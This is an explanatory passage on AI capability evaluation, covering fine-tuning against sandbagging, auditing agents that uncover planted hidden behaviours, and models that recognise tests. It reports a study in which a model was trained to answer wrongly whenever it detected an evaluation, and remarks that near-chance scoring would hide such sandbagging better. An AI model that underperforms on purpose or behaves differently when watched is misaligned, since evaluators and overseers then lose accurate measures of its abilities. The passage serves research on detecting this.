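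Evaluators who can train a model usually fine-tune it to counter sandbagging, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls the most widely adopted approach. Developers were already doing this in 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude before testing it for dangerous capabilities. They consider such a test weaker evidence than it might seem, because their own models fell far short when they learned from Llama 7B.

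Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on examples of the evaluation task before measuring a dangerous capability. They note that this can be difficult, because demonstrations from another model may disrupt the way a reasoning model thinks, and people may be unable to write perfect demonstrations of open-ended work such as research. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge results, but it brings back the exploration problem.

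Auditors looking for hidden behaviours tend to let an agent try many prompts and read the replies. In *AuditBench* (2026), the agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, and the targets are models with planted behaviours. Some of the agent's tools have another model write a varied batch of prompts, run them on the target and return the replies. The agent can steer the next batch with a hint. Other tools write the start of the target's reply, have the target write the user's side of the conversation, or read and change the target's activations. The agent did best with the tools that don't look inside the target. *AuditBench* ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target and tool set to get reliable averages.

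This is a loose form of prompt search, because the agent has no score to maximise and relies on its own judgement about which replies look odd. It suits an audit in which nobody knows in advance what to look for, whereas GEPA needs a scorer before it can start. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents, one of which uncovered a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The agents' developers also used them to help audit new models such as Claude 4.

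### When the model recognises a test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic cautions that a model may act differently if it recognises an evaluation. The test can then mislead, just as it would if the model had been switched without notice, because the evaluator is no longer measuring the behaviour users will get.

Le and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding it for wrong answers when the prompt indicated that it was being evaluated and for right answers otherwise. They varied the wording of the cue during training and used new wording in the test. The model scored 85% without the cue and 4% with it, so it had apparently learned to respond to the idea of an evaluation rather than to a particular phrase. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, so a score of 4% shows that the model can identify the right answers and avoids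 them. A model that scored about 25% with the cue would be much harder to detect, because its score would look like the result of guessing.

A prompt search might defeat this kind of sandbagging by accident, because prompts that sound less like a test would score higher and the search would keep them. The higher score would still be a valid lower bound on the model's ability. But if the questions themselves look like a benchmark, the model may recognise them whatever the instructions say. Every prompt would then score about the same, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the scores whether the model was sandbagging or unable to do the task.

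For behaviours, a model's awareness of testing can bias the measured rate in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes the rate too low. It may also treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game and play the part the scenario suggests, which makes the rate too high. Realistic prompts reduce both risks. An evaluator can also run the same scenario with and without signs of a test, as Le and colleagues did. If the results differ, the model is responding to those signs, but similar results don't rule out awareness, because the model may have recognised the test in both versions.
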